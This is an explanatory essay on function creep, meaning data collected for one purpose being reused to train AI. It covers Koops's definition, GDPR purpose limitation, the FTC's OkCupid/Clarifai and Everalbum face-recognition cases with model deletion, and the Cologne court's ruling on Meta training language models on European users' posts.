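# Function creep: how data collected for one purpose comes to train AI

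## What function creep means and how records become training data

Function creep is the gradual expansion of a system beyond its original purposes. The term is common in surveillance studies, law and data policy, where people nearly always use it as a complaint. Kornweitz gives a workplace example in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation. An employer installs a system to control who enters the company grounds, later uses it to track attendance, and during the Covid-19 pandemic uses it to check whether workers wear masks and keep their distance.

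Secondary use, a more neutral term, covers any use of data other than the one for which they were first collected. Much secondary use draws on administrative data, the records an organisation makes to run a service, such as insurance claims, case files and registrations. Nobody made these records for research, but they already exist in large numbers. Companies and public bodies that build artificial intelligence need many examples, and old records are often the cheapest source. Not every secondary use is function creep. A hospital that counts last year's appointments to plan staffing is reusing its records, and few patients would object.

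### Koops's definition

Authors used the term "function creep" for years without defining it. In *The concept of function creep*, the legal scholar Koops (2021) noted that hundreds of publications a year invoke the term, but could find no paper about the concept itself. By Koops's definition, function creep occurs when the "proper activity" of a system that processes data changes in a way that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable".

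A system's proper activity is what it ought to do, which is usually less than what it can do. A Utrecht course page on *function creep* gives the example of a hammer, which can crush a skull but whose function is to hit nails. Calling an activity "proper" is a judgement, since somebody has to say what the system is for.

A change is transformative when it alters the kind of thing a system is used for. Using a badge system to open more doors only expands it, but using it to dock workers' pay for lateness makes it a different system, even if the software is nearly the same.

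Function creep is imperceptible when nobody notices, while it is happening, that the change is one of kind. Each step looks like a small extension of the last, so the change, in Koops's terms, looks linear but is not. This can happen without secrecy, since an operator may announce every step yet never submit the overall change for a decision.

The word "therewith" indicates that the change is contestable because of the other features in the definition. The people affected had no occasion to discuss the change, so they may fairly dispute it once they see it. Koops also separates creep from innovation on this basis. The concern is partly the new function and partly the failure to acknowledge it as a transformation that calls for discussion. The new use doesn't have to be wrong to meet the definition.

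Koops relates function creep to several older ideas, two of which help to explain why it is hard to stop. One is reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to fit the means they have. For example, a manager may find a reason to want attendance data because the data already exist. The other is the ratchet effect, in which each extension is easier to make than to undo. Koops also observes that the word "creep" suggests slowness, invisibility, stealth and uncanniness. People who use the word are generally asking for a debate that has not taken place.

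### Kornweitz's objection

Kornweitz argues that function creep is unexceptional, calling it "the modus operandi of any algorithmic system". Kornweitz points out that designers build face recognition and similar systems for repurposing, and that this flexibility is one of their core features. On what Kornweitz calls the standard view, designers control what a system does, and creep is a fault that tighter design or regular review can correct. Kornweitz counts Koops's definition among those that explain creep by a system's technical properties.

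The media scholar Mark Andrejevic had made a similar point earlier about statistical techniques. In a passage from the book *Infoglut*, reproduced in Carrigan's *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep* (2015), he notes that the techniques used to score credit risk or spot customers about to switch phone company can also be used to track terrorists. This makes repurposing data "all but irresistible". Other scholars point to different causes. *Reassembling surveillance creep*, by Bøge and Lauritsen, contrasts a determinist account, in which surveillance technology spreads by a logic of its own, with one in which creep occurs because users are creative.

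Kornweitz's hardest case for Koops concerns a use of data that never took place. The UN World Food Programme keeps biometric data on people who receive food aid. When it announced a partnership with Palantir, a US data analytics firm with ties to the intelligence sector, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would think they were supplying data to American agencies. The programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data. No system had changed what it did, but the possibility of a new use put people in danger. Kornweitz takes this as proof that Koops's definition is too narrow. One could equally say that the workers feared function creep before any had occurred, which leaves the definition intact. Kornweitz is also a little hard on Koops, since "proper" and "contestable" both describe human judgement rather than software.

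Kornweitz is more convincing about who decides a system's purpose. Powerful parties define that purpose, so anyone who complains of function creep is measuring the change against a norm those parties set. If an operator describes the purpose broadly enough, it can put the system to new uses without departing from it.

The choice of word mainly affects who has to give reasons. An operator may go ahead with a new use that counts as innovation, leaving critics to show harm, but must explain one that counts as creep. Koops's remedy for creep is to assess regularly what the system does, argue openly why a change fits what it ought to do, and adjust the system where needed. On Kornweitz's account, such a review settles little when the party that runs it also wrote the purpose.

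Defenders of innovation have a case. Reuse has driven progress in machine learning, and it can spare people additional consent notices, as Biega (2023) points out in *Data Repurposing through Compatibility*. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) mentions recordings from voice-operated devices that developers use to train software to predict the speaker's health. Some speakers would welcome this use of their recordings, and others would be appalled by it. The views of Koops and Kornweitz are also partly compatible, since a kind of change may be routine across an industry even though the people in the records never had the chance to discuss it.

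### Purpose limitation, pseudonyms and anonymity

Data protection law tries to settle in advance what personal data may be used for. Under the principle of purpose limitation, an organisation that collects personal data for a stated purpose may not use them for an incompatible one. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places this duty on the data controller, the person or body that decides why and how to use the data and is legally responsible for that use. A controller that wants to use the data for a new purpose can ask for consent, rely on an exemption such as the one for scientific research, or carry out a compatibility test to assess whether the new purpose is close enough to the original.

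The principle goes back at least to a set of fair information practices from 1973, and it fits awkwardly with machine learning, which is used to find patterns nobody anticipated. Many big data enthusiasts wanted to abolish it for that reason, according to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), but EU lawmakers kept it. Biega and Finck think the lawmakers were right, citing evidence that additional data bring diminishing returns in many settings, so limits on data reduce accuracy less than the critics suppose.

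Purpose limitation applies to a dataset only as long as the data counts as personal. In pseudonymised data, a code replaces direct identifiers such as names, but people may still be identifiable by other means. In anonymised data, nobody can identify the people any longer by means reasonably likely to be available and used, so data protection law no longer applies.

A dispute that reached the EU's highest court shows how the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, collected comments from affected individuals. It replaced the direct identifiers with alphanumeric codes and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, according to Mondaq's *It's Nothing Personal*. The Board kept the key and Deloitte had no copy, so for the Board the comments were pseudonymised but still personal. The court held in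 2025 that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal "in all cases and for every person", as quoted in Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers*. For a recipient such as Deloitte, the data are personal only if it could realistically find out who the people were.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, has since built this relative standard into draft guidance. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, though it need not be zero. Deleting names is seldom enough, because a rare combination of ordinary attributes can identify one person. Anonymous data can also become personal again as identification techniques improve and more outside information becomes available.

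### Models, labels and proxy labels

A model is a computer program that uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into a prediction. Training sets those numbers. The model guesses the answer for an example from past records. The training procedure then compares the guess with the recorded answer and adjusts the parameters slightly so that the next guess is closer. After many rounds, the parameters hold a kind of compressed summary of the patterns in the records.

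A label is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict. For a bank that wants to predict default, the label is whether a past borrower repaid. A language model learns to continue a text, so its label is the next word, which nobody has to add by hand. This is one reason ordinary posts and web pages are so useful to developers.

Records often don't contain what users want to know, so developers choose a proxy label, a recorded quantity that the model learns to predict instead. For example, the need for medical care is hard to record and its cost is easy, so a model may predict the cost of patients' care while its users read the result as a measure of how ill the patients are. Reuse makes such errors more likely. Biega warns that people who take data out of its original context may pick an inappropriate proxy or misread what a column means. Administrative data can also contain systematic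 errors, known as coding bias, because of how and why staff entered the codes.

### From collection to deployment

A data pipeline is the chain of steps by which an organisation collects, stores, links and cleans data and delivers them to a user or a model. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) follows data through an entire pipeline in a hypothetical case. A research group at a public university hospital wants to predict psychiatric diagnoses from people's voices. Patients volunteer recordings and anonymised medical records for the purpose of improving diagnosis and treatment, and the group builds its model.

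Whoever collects data should state a purpose for it. The hospital's purpose is clear, but with web data the purpose can change at this first step. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) describe two typical situations. A developer either copies material from the internet, itself or through a contractor, or takes over a dataset that another organisation has already scraped. This is the start of the developer's pipeline, but it is already a second use of a forum post that someone wrote years ago for other readers.

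Stored records stay the same, but the purposes they are used for can change over time. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point out that a different company may put the data to a secondary use years later, after a merger or takeover. The GDPR limits how long a controller may keep data in identifiable form, but allows longer periods for archives, research and statistics.

Linkage joins records about the same person from different sources. In the hospital, the recordings become useful for prediction only when the group matches each voice with a diagnosis. Linked records can reveal information that neither source contained, and people who provided one record may never have imagined it being combined with the other. Records can be linked without names. In an example from the EDPB, several websites send an advertising company a pseudonym derived from technical traits of each visitor's device, and the company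 uses it to track and profile visitors across the sites.

Developers next prepare the training set. *Black Box Absorption* (2025), a paper on how language models may take in their users' ideas, describes how developers combine human-labelled data with material selected by automated filters, then clean the result and remove duplicates. When developers choose a label, they also decide what a record will be used for. A psychiatrist wrote the diagnosis to guide one patient's treatment, but developers use it as the correct answer when they train a program to classify everyone's voice.

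Developers then train a model on the data, sometimes for a single task, as with the hospital's model. Developers of general-purpose models have no single task in mind, and *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of a large web-scraped dataset, finds that this conflicts with the duty to specify a purpose.

The change of purpose is easiest to see at deployment, when the finished model is used on new cases. In the imagined case, the hospital passes its model to an insurance company, which applies it to the voices of people who call its hotline and uses the results in assessing their risk. The insurer could also obtain the anonymised dataset and train its own model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier consider this plausible, citing reports that UK Biobank, a large British health research database, shared anonymised data with insurers.

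### What training adds to ordinary reuse

People reused files long before machine learning, and reusing a case file can do harm without any model. But training on records also produces a model, which an organisation may still hold after it deletes the records or loses permission to see them. Biega and Finck list, among the obstacles to enforcing the law, the lack of any practical way to remove personal data from a trained model without considerable expense and environmental impact. The obvious method, retraining the model from the start without the disputed records, is expensive.

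The model is also a file that its owner can copy, sell or publish, and whoever receives it needs none of the original data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that if the developers used strong anonymisation techniques during training, the parameters are anonymous data and the GDPR's purpose limitation no longer applies to them. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation narrow this gap somewhat. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) notes that information extracted by prompting a model can defeat the claim of anonymity if that information relies on the underlying data and could affect an identifiable person's rights or interests.

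Anyone with a copy of the model can then adapt it to other tasks, either by fine-tuning it (a shorter round of training on new examples) or by building it into a larger system. The insurer might make the voice model one component of its risk formula. A prediction of depression would then affect the applicant's score, but the applicant couldn't see the prediction.

That applicant need not be in the training data, so the patients' recordings can have consequences for strangers. The EDPB's draft offers little help here, as one of its examples shows. A bank learns from an anonymised loan history that people with certain attributes tend not to repay, and applies that pattern to a new applicant. The inference about the applicant does not make the loan history personal data, because it rests on a general pattern and not on any record of that person. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier accept that the GDPR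 applies when the bank or the insurer scores somebody. But they would attach the purpose limit to the model itself, because an applicant for insurance who refuses consent to the scoring may get no policy.

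## Dating and photo-storage pictures used for face recognition

In the United States, a dating site and a photo-storage app supplied their users' pictures for training face-recognition models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, took action over both. It relied on a ban on deceiving consumers because it had no general rule of purpose limitation to apply, so each case depended on what the company had told its users.

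A face-recognition model turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers called a face embedding. Developers train it to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and less similar lists for pictures of different people. Training requires pictures of many people, preferably several of each person, and dating profiles and family albums often contain these.

### OkCupid gives its users' photos to Clarifai

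Four friends founded the dating site OkCupid in 2001. Match, which owns about forty-five dating platforms, bought it ten years later. Members upload photos and describe their looks, personality and interests to find a partner. Much of what the public knows about the site's dealings with Clarifai, an American AI company, comes from the *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* that the FTC filed in 2026 against OkCupid's operator, Humor Rainbow, and an affiliate, Match Group Americas. The two companies neither admit nor deny the allegations.

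In September 2014 Clarifai's founder, Matthew Zeiler, emailed Maxwell Krohn, one of OkCupid's founders, to ask for users' photos. Zeiler wrote that Clarifai was collecting data and that OkCupid "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data for this", according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026).

OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million photos, along with each user's demographic and location information. The operator's president and its chief technology officer helped arrange the transfer. Clarifai paid nothing and did no work for OkCupid in return. According to the FTC, OkCupid provided the data because its founders had all invested in Clarifai. They included the operator's president and the founder who had gone on to run Match Group, LLC, a sister company.

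OkCupid and Clarifai signed no formal agreement, and OkCupid set no restrictions on the data, so Clarifai alone decided how to use the photos. A contract might have limited Clarifai to a stated purpose, set a deletion date and barred it from sharing the photos. Lawyers recommend terms like these in ArentFox Schiff's *FTC’s OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints*.

Clarifai's software identifies people in images and video and can also analyse their age, race and gender. Demographic details would make convenient labels for training a model to estimate those traits, but the FTC did not describe how Clarifai used them. According to Reuters, the company has also had contracts with the US military. Someone who posted a dating photo in 2014 had no reason to expect any of this.

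### Exposure, denial and delay

A New York Times article made the transfer public in 2019. Zeiler had said that OkCupid's founders gave him access to the photos and had invested in his company, according to Global Dating Insights' *OkCupid profiles reportedly used to train facial recognition algorithms*. The FTC alleges that executives at Match and OkCupid knew the article was coming and prepared a statement denying any help to Clarifai. OkCupid told users who asked that any suggestion it had released their information to Clarifai was false.

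In March 2020 the FTC served Match with a civil investigative demand, a legally enforceable request for documents. In a petition described by the National Law Review (2022), the FTC complained that Match had withheld almost all the relevant internal messages, claiming they were confidential communications with lawyers. According to Biometric Update's *Match.com wants FTC court proceedings over users biometric data privacy kept quiet*, the dispute concerned 136 documents, and Match asked the court to seal the case and let it litigate under a pseudonym. A federal court eventually enforced the FTC's demand. The FTC filed its complaint on 30 March 2026, more than eleven years after the transfer and more than six years after the newspaper article.

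Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act restricts the collection of face data without consent and allows individuals to sue. A federal court in Illinois dismissed a claim against Clarifai, which had only two customers in the state and had earned seven cents from them. The National Law Review reports that the court considered these sales too small to give it jurisdiction. In March 2022 an OkCupid user, Jordan Stein, brought a proposed class action under the same law in Delaware, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clarifai Accused of Scraping Biometric Data from OKCupid Photos* (2022).

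### The settlement and Clarifai's deletion

The FTC and the two companies settled on the day the agency filed its complaint. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars the companies from misrepresenting how and why they collect, use, share or delete personal information, or how their privacy controls work. The ban is called permanent but expires with the order after 20 years. It applies only to OkCupid and any dating service that succeeds it, so it does not cover Match's better-known Tinder.

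The companies must give their managers copies of the order, report on their compliance after a year and keep certain records. They pay no penalty and need not tell the people in the photos what happened. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) points out that many earlier FTC privacy settlements did require notice and a compliance programme. A settlement of this type has the force of law only once a judge signs it, and the FTC still listed the case as pending in April 2026.

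The order does not require anyone to delete the photos or any model trained on them. Clarifai is not a party to it, and the FTC did not accuse the company of wrongdoing. Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data, according to a document seen by Reuters. It is unclear whether the FTC had asked for the certification. On 16 April, Clarifai told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress from Massachusetts, that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos and that no third party had received the data.

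Clarifai did not answer when Reuters asked how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. Trahan welcomed the deletion but said the FTC "should have never settled for less". An FTC spokesperson, Joe Simonson, dismissed the criticism as "a completely baseless issue manufactured by Democrats". OkCupid's spokesperson said the company admitted no wrongdoing and had settled to resolve an issue from 2014 and move forward, as quoted in Briefly's *OkCupid gave 3 million dating-app photos to facial recognition firm, FTC says*.

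### How Everalbum trained on its users' photos

Five years earlier the FTC had obtained much more from Everalbum, a California company that launched a photo-storage app called Ever in 2015. About 12 million people installed the app and uploaded pictures to free up space on their phones, and it sorted the pictures into albums by place and date. Everalbum moved from storage to face recognition in several steps, so it fits Koops's definition of function creep more closely than OkCupid's single transfer does.

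In February 2017 Everalbum added a feature called Friends, which grouped pictures by the faces in them and let users attach a name such as "Mom". The FTC's *Complaint* describes how the company switched face recognition on for every user of the mobile app and offered no way to turn it off. From May 2018 it asked users in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the European Union for permission first. It did not ask users elsewhere until April 2019. Of the roughly 300,000 people who then responded, about a quarter turned the feature off.

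From July 2018, a help page on Everalbum's website told all users that by turning on face recognition they were agreeing to let the company use the faces in their pictures, though most users had never turned it on themselves. Everalbum also told customers that deactivating an account would permanently delete their photos and videos. About 36,000 people deactivated their accounts, but the company kept all their pictures until at least October 2019.

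Everalbum first ran Friends on publicly available technology but soon began to develop its own. Between September 2017 and August 2019, it built four training datasets that combined millions of faces from users' photos with faces from public collections. It used scripts to select pictures that were sharp and large enough, and people who had a minimum number of tagged images. Users who tagged pictures "Mom" to find them again were therefore also sorting training examples for Everalbum.

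Everalbum discarded the technology it made from the 2017 dataset and from another it compiled in April 2018. It left users who seemed to live in Illinois, Texas, Washington or the European Union out of a June 2018 dataset, and sent the resulting technology to a US government standards institute for accuracy tests. For the August 2019 dataset, it took pictures only from users who had switched face recognition on or clicked "Yes" when asked. Everalbum used the technology built from that dataset in Ever and in Paravision, a face-recognition product for businesses that need security, access control or payment systems. According to the FTC, it did not give Paravision's customers any of the photos.

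Even the users who clicked "Yes" had not agreed to this. Everalbum had asked them whether Ever should use face recognition to create albums "of you and your friends", without mentioning Paravision or training. Nobody had asked the friends, although on its help page, Everalbum treated the user's choice as confirmation that everyone in the pictures approved.

### What Everalbum had to delete

The deletion terms in the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* cover three kinds of material:

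- Within 30 days, photos and videos from users who had asked to deactivate their accounts.
- Within 90 days, face embeddings made from the pictures of users who had not expressly consented to them.
- Within 90 days, any model or algorithm that Everalbum had developed "in whole or in part" with images or other biometric information from Ever's users.

For each deadline, Everalbum had to send the FTC a sworn statement that it had complied. It could keep material that another law or a court required it to preserve, but it had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why.

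The FTC announced the settlement in January 2021 and made it final that May. According to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*, the company said it had already deleted the data and algorithms. The company had closed the Ever app in August 2020, according to JD Supra's *FTC Settles with Everalbum Over Misuse of Facial Recognition Technology*.

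Rohit Chopra, then one of the FTC's five commissioners, welcomed the result as an "important course correction". Chopra (2021), in *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, pointed to settlements that had let Google and Facebook keep technology they had improved with unlawfully obtained data. He also argued that state law had made a difference, since Everalbum took more care with people in the three states that had passed laws on biometric data. Consistent with this, the company left users in those states out of the June 2018 dataset and asked them for permission almost a year before it asked other Americans.

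### Why a broader promise can permit the same reuse

Both cases rest on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". To establish deception, the FTC must show that a company told consumers something false or misleading, expressly or by implication, and that the statement was material, meaning likely to affect what consumers did. The statement need not be prominent, and Everalbum's was on a help page. Perkins Coie's *Everalbum Settles FTC Claims Alleging Deceptive Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) notes that the FTC often brings such cases even when a company had no apparent intention to deceive.

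OkCupid's 2014 privacy policy said it might share personal information with service providers, business partners, companies in the same group, and authorities with a legal claim to it. OkCupid promised to inform users and let them opt out before sharing with anyone else. Clarifai belonged to none of these categories, and users received no notice. Those facts are enough to support the FTC's single charge. The FTC's complaint did not mention face recognition, and the charge would have been the same if Clarifai had wanted the photos for an advertising campaign.

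If OkCupid's policy had told users that it might share their photos with technology companies to develop new products, Clarifai could have received the same three million pictures and trained the same models, and the FTC would have had no false statement to cite. The actual policy came close to allowing the transfer because it permitted sharing with "business partners", and Clarifai might have become one by signing a contract and paying a modest fee. EU law, by contrast, requires a controller to consider whether the new use is compatible with the original purpose, whatever its policy says.

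Companies can therefore reduce their legal risk by promising less. ArentFox Schiff advises its readers to make sure their privacy notices cover any sharing with AI companies, and to avoid phrases such as "we never" unless they are certain to stay true. This is sound advice for a client, and it may lead to more honest notices, but it supports Kornweitz's point that whoever runs a system gets to define its purpose.

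A company with a broad privacy policy can still face legal claims. A misleading omission can count as deception, so a vague sentence deep in the policy may not be enough if the app gives users a different impression. State biometric laws and federal rules on children's data also apply. The FTC can also charge a practice as unfair without finding a broken promise, but it has to show that the practice injured consumers. Perkins Coie suspects that doubts about proving injury kept the agency from bringing an unfairness charge against Everalbum. ArentFox Schiff sees the OkCupid case as a deliberate turn away from the previous administration's more ambitious unfairness cases.

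Everalbum's settlement went further than the charges behind it. The FTC brought two counts, one over the company's claim that users controlled face recognition and one over its promise to delete photos. The FTC described the training at length but brought no count over it. Perkins Coie found this unusual because the most severe part of the remedy was based on the training. Under the settlement, before Everalbum uses Americans' biometric information to train a face-recognition model, it must also disclose every purpose to them, separately from any privacy policy, and obtain their express consent. This requirement is close to purpose limitation, but it applies only to Everalbum.

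Neither company paid a fine. Section 5 does not allow the FTC to seek civil penalties for a first offence, as the FTC (2021) explained to the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group that had criticised the lack of a fine. A company that later breaks its settlement can face penalties, which in 2021 were up to $43,280 per violation. Deterring a first offence therefore depends mostly on the terms of the settlement, and OkCupid's terms require little more than telling the truth in future.

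### What deleting a model can undo

Model deletion means destroying a model as well as its training data because the data was wrongly obtained or used. US lawyers often call this algorithmic disgorgement, by analogy with orders to hand over illegal profits. The law firm Perkins Coie said that, to its knowledge, Everalbum's settlement was the first in which the FTC required model deletion.

The case for deleting models as well as photos is partly about incentives. *Position* (2026), a paper on copyright and AI training, argues that a company allowed to keep its model after deleting the source files has turned the violation into a permanent commercial asset. If the likely penalty is also smaller than the price of a licence, taking the data becomes the rational choice. OkCupid's photos were free, but the same reasoning applies, because if Clarifai had deleted only the photos, it would have kept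 the models it wanted them for.

Deleting a whole model also makes technical sense because developers can seldom isolate what one set of pictures contributed to it. *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023) reviews ways to remove the effect of particular data without retraining from scratch. In one of them, developers divide the data into portions, train a smaller model on each and average the results. If one portion turns out to be tainted, they drop its model from the average. This works only if they planned for it before training. Everalbum's settlement avoids the difficulty by covering models developed "in whole or in part" from users' photos, so nobody has to measure how much the photos contributed.

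One objection to that breadth is that a company could lose a valuable model because a small fraction of its training data was improper. Perkins Coie warns that such a duty could threaten the survival of some businesses. For copyright cases, *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) favours graded remedies that courts would fit to the harm and the nature of the infringement. The objection is weaker for Everalbum, which had used millions of its users' faces, than for a developer with a few improper pictures among billions. But Everalbum also had to delete models trained only on public datasets and data from users who had clicked "Yes", and the FTC never asked a court to decide whether that click covered training.

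Deleting a model stops the company from using it again, but doesn't remove copies that customers run on their own machines or that other people downloaded after the company published it. When *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) appeared, nobody knew how the FTC would treat a company that had openly released a model it was later told to delete.

A developer can derive a new model from an old one by fine-tuning it, so that the new model starts from the old parameters, or by training a new model on the old one's outputs, so that it learns from the old parameters without containing them. The wording of Everalbum's settlement probably covers a fine-tuned model. It less clearly covers a model trained on outputs, because the definition refers to models developed "using" users' biometric information and does not mention derived models.

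Deletion also cannot reverse what a company gained while the model was in use. Everalbum could learn from its accuracy tests and apply the lessons to a later system. Clarifai had OkCupid's photos for up to eleven and a half years, long enough to build products with them, win customers and replace early models with better ones. A company may lose very little by deleting a model after that long, since a face-recognition model from 2014 would have been badly out of date by 2026. Clarifai said it had not shared the data, but it could still have licensed the models. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* notes that it is unknown whether the models survive elsewhere through licensing or derived models.

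Outsiders cannot verify much of what the companies say they deleted. Everalbum had to confirm its deletions under oath and give the FTC access to its records, and the FTC promised to publish the company's compliance report with trade secrets removed. Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data, and told a congressional office that it had deleted the models. The OkCupid settlement does not require Clarifai to keep records of what it destroyed, so it would be difficult to establish later whether one of its current models was derived from one trained on the dating photos.

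## Facebook and Instagram posts used to train Meta's language models

In May 2025, Meta began training its language models on years of public Facebook and Instagram posts by European users. Unlike the FTC in the OkCupid and Everalbum cases, a European regulator did not need to find a broken promise. Meta had to meet two requirements under the GDPR.

One is purpose limitation. Under Article 5(1)(b), the purpose a controller states must be "specified, explicit and legitimate". The law presumes that research is compatible with it. For most other new uses, the controller must carry out the compatibility test in Article 6(4), which lists five factors:

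- any link between the original purpose and the new one
- the context in which the controller collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned
- the nature of the data, especially whether they are sensitive
- the possible consequences for those people
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation

The other requirement is a legal basis. Article 6(1) lists six, including consent, the performance of a contract and the controller's "legitimate interests". Meta chose legitimate interests, so it did not need people's permission but had to let them object. The GDPR's preamble suggests that a compatible new use needs no legal basis of its own, and some commentators would apply this to AI training. The German court that reviewed Meta's plan disagreed, holding that Article 6(4), the provision on compatible uses, does not by itself permit processing.

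### The plan, the pause and the restart

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is Meta's lead regulator in the EU. Meta told the DPC in March 2024 that it wanted to train a language model on public content shared by adults (DPC, 2025). On 10 June, Meta announced that training would begin on 26 June. According to Meta's *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (2024), the company would not use private messages with friends and family, and its models would learn patterns such as colloquial phrases and local references, not identify particular people.

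The Vienna privacy group noyb, led by the activist Max Schrems, complained to 11 national regulators (ABC News, *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*). It asked for a preliminary stop and an urgent procedure (Wolters Kluwer, *Meta's AI Arriving in Europe*). Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) also had concerns and asked Meta to wait. On 14 June, it welcomed Meta's decision to pause its plans (DPC, 2024). Meta called the request "a step backwards for European innovation" (Silicon Republic). Schrems pointed out that Meta had not changed its privacy policy, so the pause was not legally binding.

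In September the DPC asked the EDPB for a formal opinion, hoping to get Europe's regulators to agree on an approach. The EDPB adopted one on 17 December, and Meta revised its plan. In *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), published in April, Meta announced that it would train on adults' public posts and comments and on people's questions to its assistant, Meta AI. Meta would notify users in the apps and by email. The training covered old posts as well as new ones, according to Ísland.is' *Meta starts training its artificial intelligence using Europeans’ personal data* (2025), an official Icelandic notice that urged anyone who wanted to object to do so quickly.

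This time the DPC let Meta go ahead. Meta acted on the regulator's recommendations, and the DPC told the company to report in October 2025 on how well its safeguards were working. Hamburg's data protection commissioner began urgent proceedings to keep German users' data out of the training for at least three more months, according to press reports cited by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). A German consumer association also asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction. The court refused it on 23 May, and Meta started training four days later (Taylor Wessing, July 2025).

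### The three steps of the legitimate-interest test

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) gives regulators guidance on AI models in general and neither approves nor rejects Meta's plan. It confirms that a developer that passes a three-step test may rely on legitimate interests.

First, the developer needs an interest that is lawful, clearly described and real rather than speculative. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify.

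The second step tests whether the training is necessary. Training on personal data must serve the interest, and there must be no less intrusive way to do so. If a model trained without personal data would be enough, the developer may not use personal data. The amount of data must also be proportionate.

In the third step, the developer weighs its interest against the interests and rights of the people in the data. The balance depends largely on which uses of their data those people could reasonably expect. The EDPB's considerations include whether the data were public, what privacy settings the site offered, and whether people gave the data to the developer directly. Mentioning a use in a privacy policy is not enough to make it reasonably expected.

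If the balancing test goes against the developer, extra safeguards may change the result. The EDPB's examples include replacing real names with fake ones, leaving time between collecting the data and training on them, and offering an unconditional opt-out. Measures the GDPR already requires do not count as extra safeguards. Article 21 already lets people object to processing based on legitimate interests, on grounds relating to their particular situation, and the controller must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. An opt-out therefore counts only if it is more generous than this right.

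Under the opinion, if a developer trains a model unlawfully, a regulator can fine the developer, order it to delete part of the dataset or, if that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, order it to delete the whole dataset or the model. The FTC likewise required Everalbum to delete models. But the EDPB accepts that if the developer makes the model truly anonymous after unlawful training, the GDPR does not apply to running the model, and the earlier breach does not make that use unlawful.

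### Why the Cologne court refused an injunction

The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published the Cologne judgment. The ruling is an interim one after a summary review, so Meta only had to show that its factual claims were more likely true than not. The association challenged Meta's use of public posts but not its use of people's conversations with Meta AI.

At the first step, the court readily accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest. Meta said it wanted to offer an assistant that could answer questions in chats, help plan a holiday, draft texts and create images and audio, all adapted to regional customs. A commercial interest can be legitimate, and Meta was about to act on this one.

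On necessity, the association suggested that Meta could use anonymised or synthetic data (artificial records made to resemble real ones) or only conversations with Meta AI, and argued that Meta had to justify every item of data. The court found no sufficiently reliable alternative and refused to set a standard that no developer could meet, because that would make the legal basis useless for training. Hamburg's commissioner, who spoke at the hearing, accepted that the training was necessary in principle but had doubts about details such as car number plates and credit card numbers. The court considered that Meta's de-identification of the data addressed these doubts.

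The balancing of interests was closer. The court held that users had to expect AI training for what they posted from 26 June 2024, the start date in Meta's first announcement, but not for older posts. Most users had long known nothing about AI training, and Meta's terms prohibited scraping, the automated copying of content from its sites. Meta cited other AI companies that scrape the web, but the court replied that an industry's possibly abusive practices cannot determine what people may expect. It also thought training a language model went far beyond the product improvements users might have foreseen.

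The court still ruled for Meta on the older posts. Anyone could already read them and find them with a search engine, so the court expected little new harm from disclosure. Users had about six weeks to make their posts private or object. The court also gave Meta's interest extra weight because EU lawmakers had written in the AI Act that they wanted Europe to lead in trustworthy AI.

An opt-out does not protect everyone. People who appear in someone else's photo depend on the account holder to object, and may not use Facebook at all. Schools, kindergartens and companies could not object on behalf of their accounts. The court acknowledged these gaps and the risk that adults had posted pictures of children, but considered the intrusion fairly minor given Meta's other safeguards. It also accepted that data can be deleted from a trained model only to a limited extent. Meta told the court that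 if people objected later, it would leave their data out of future training, so that the information would gradually fade.

Sensitive data was the most difficult issue. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about health, religion, political opinions and similar matters, with limited exceptions. One exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves. The court applied it to users' public posts about their own lives, but could not apply it to their posts about other people. In 2023 the EU's highest court had held that if a dataset contains even one sensitive item that cannot be separated from the rest at collection, and no exception applies, the prohibition covers the entire dataset.

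The Cologne judges avoided this problem by comparing Meta to a search engine operator, which has to deal with sensitive data about a person only once that person asks. They reasoned that a literal reading would make it impossible to train generative AI on mass data in Europe, and that lawmakers would have said so in the AI Act if they had wanted that. This is the weakest part of the judgment, because the court also noted that the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected. The AI Act's silence is therefore weak support for an exception to the GDPR. According to heise's *Cologne ruling*, the judges were not entirely sure either, and left open the possibility of asking the EU's highest court in full proceedings.

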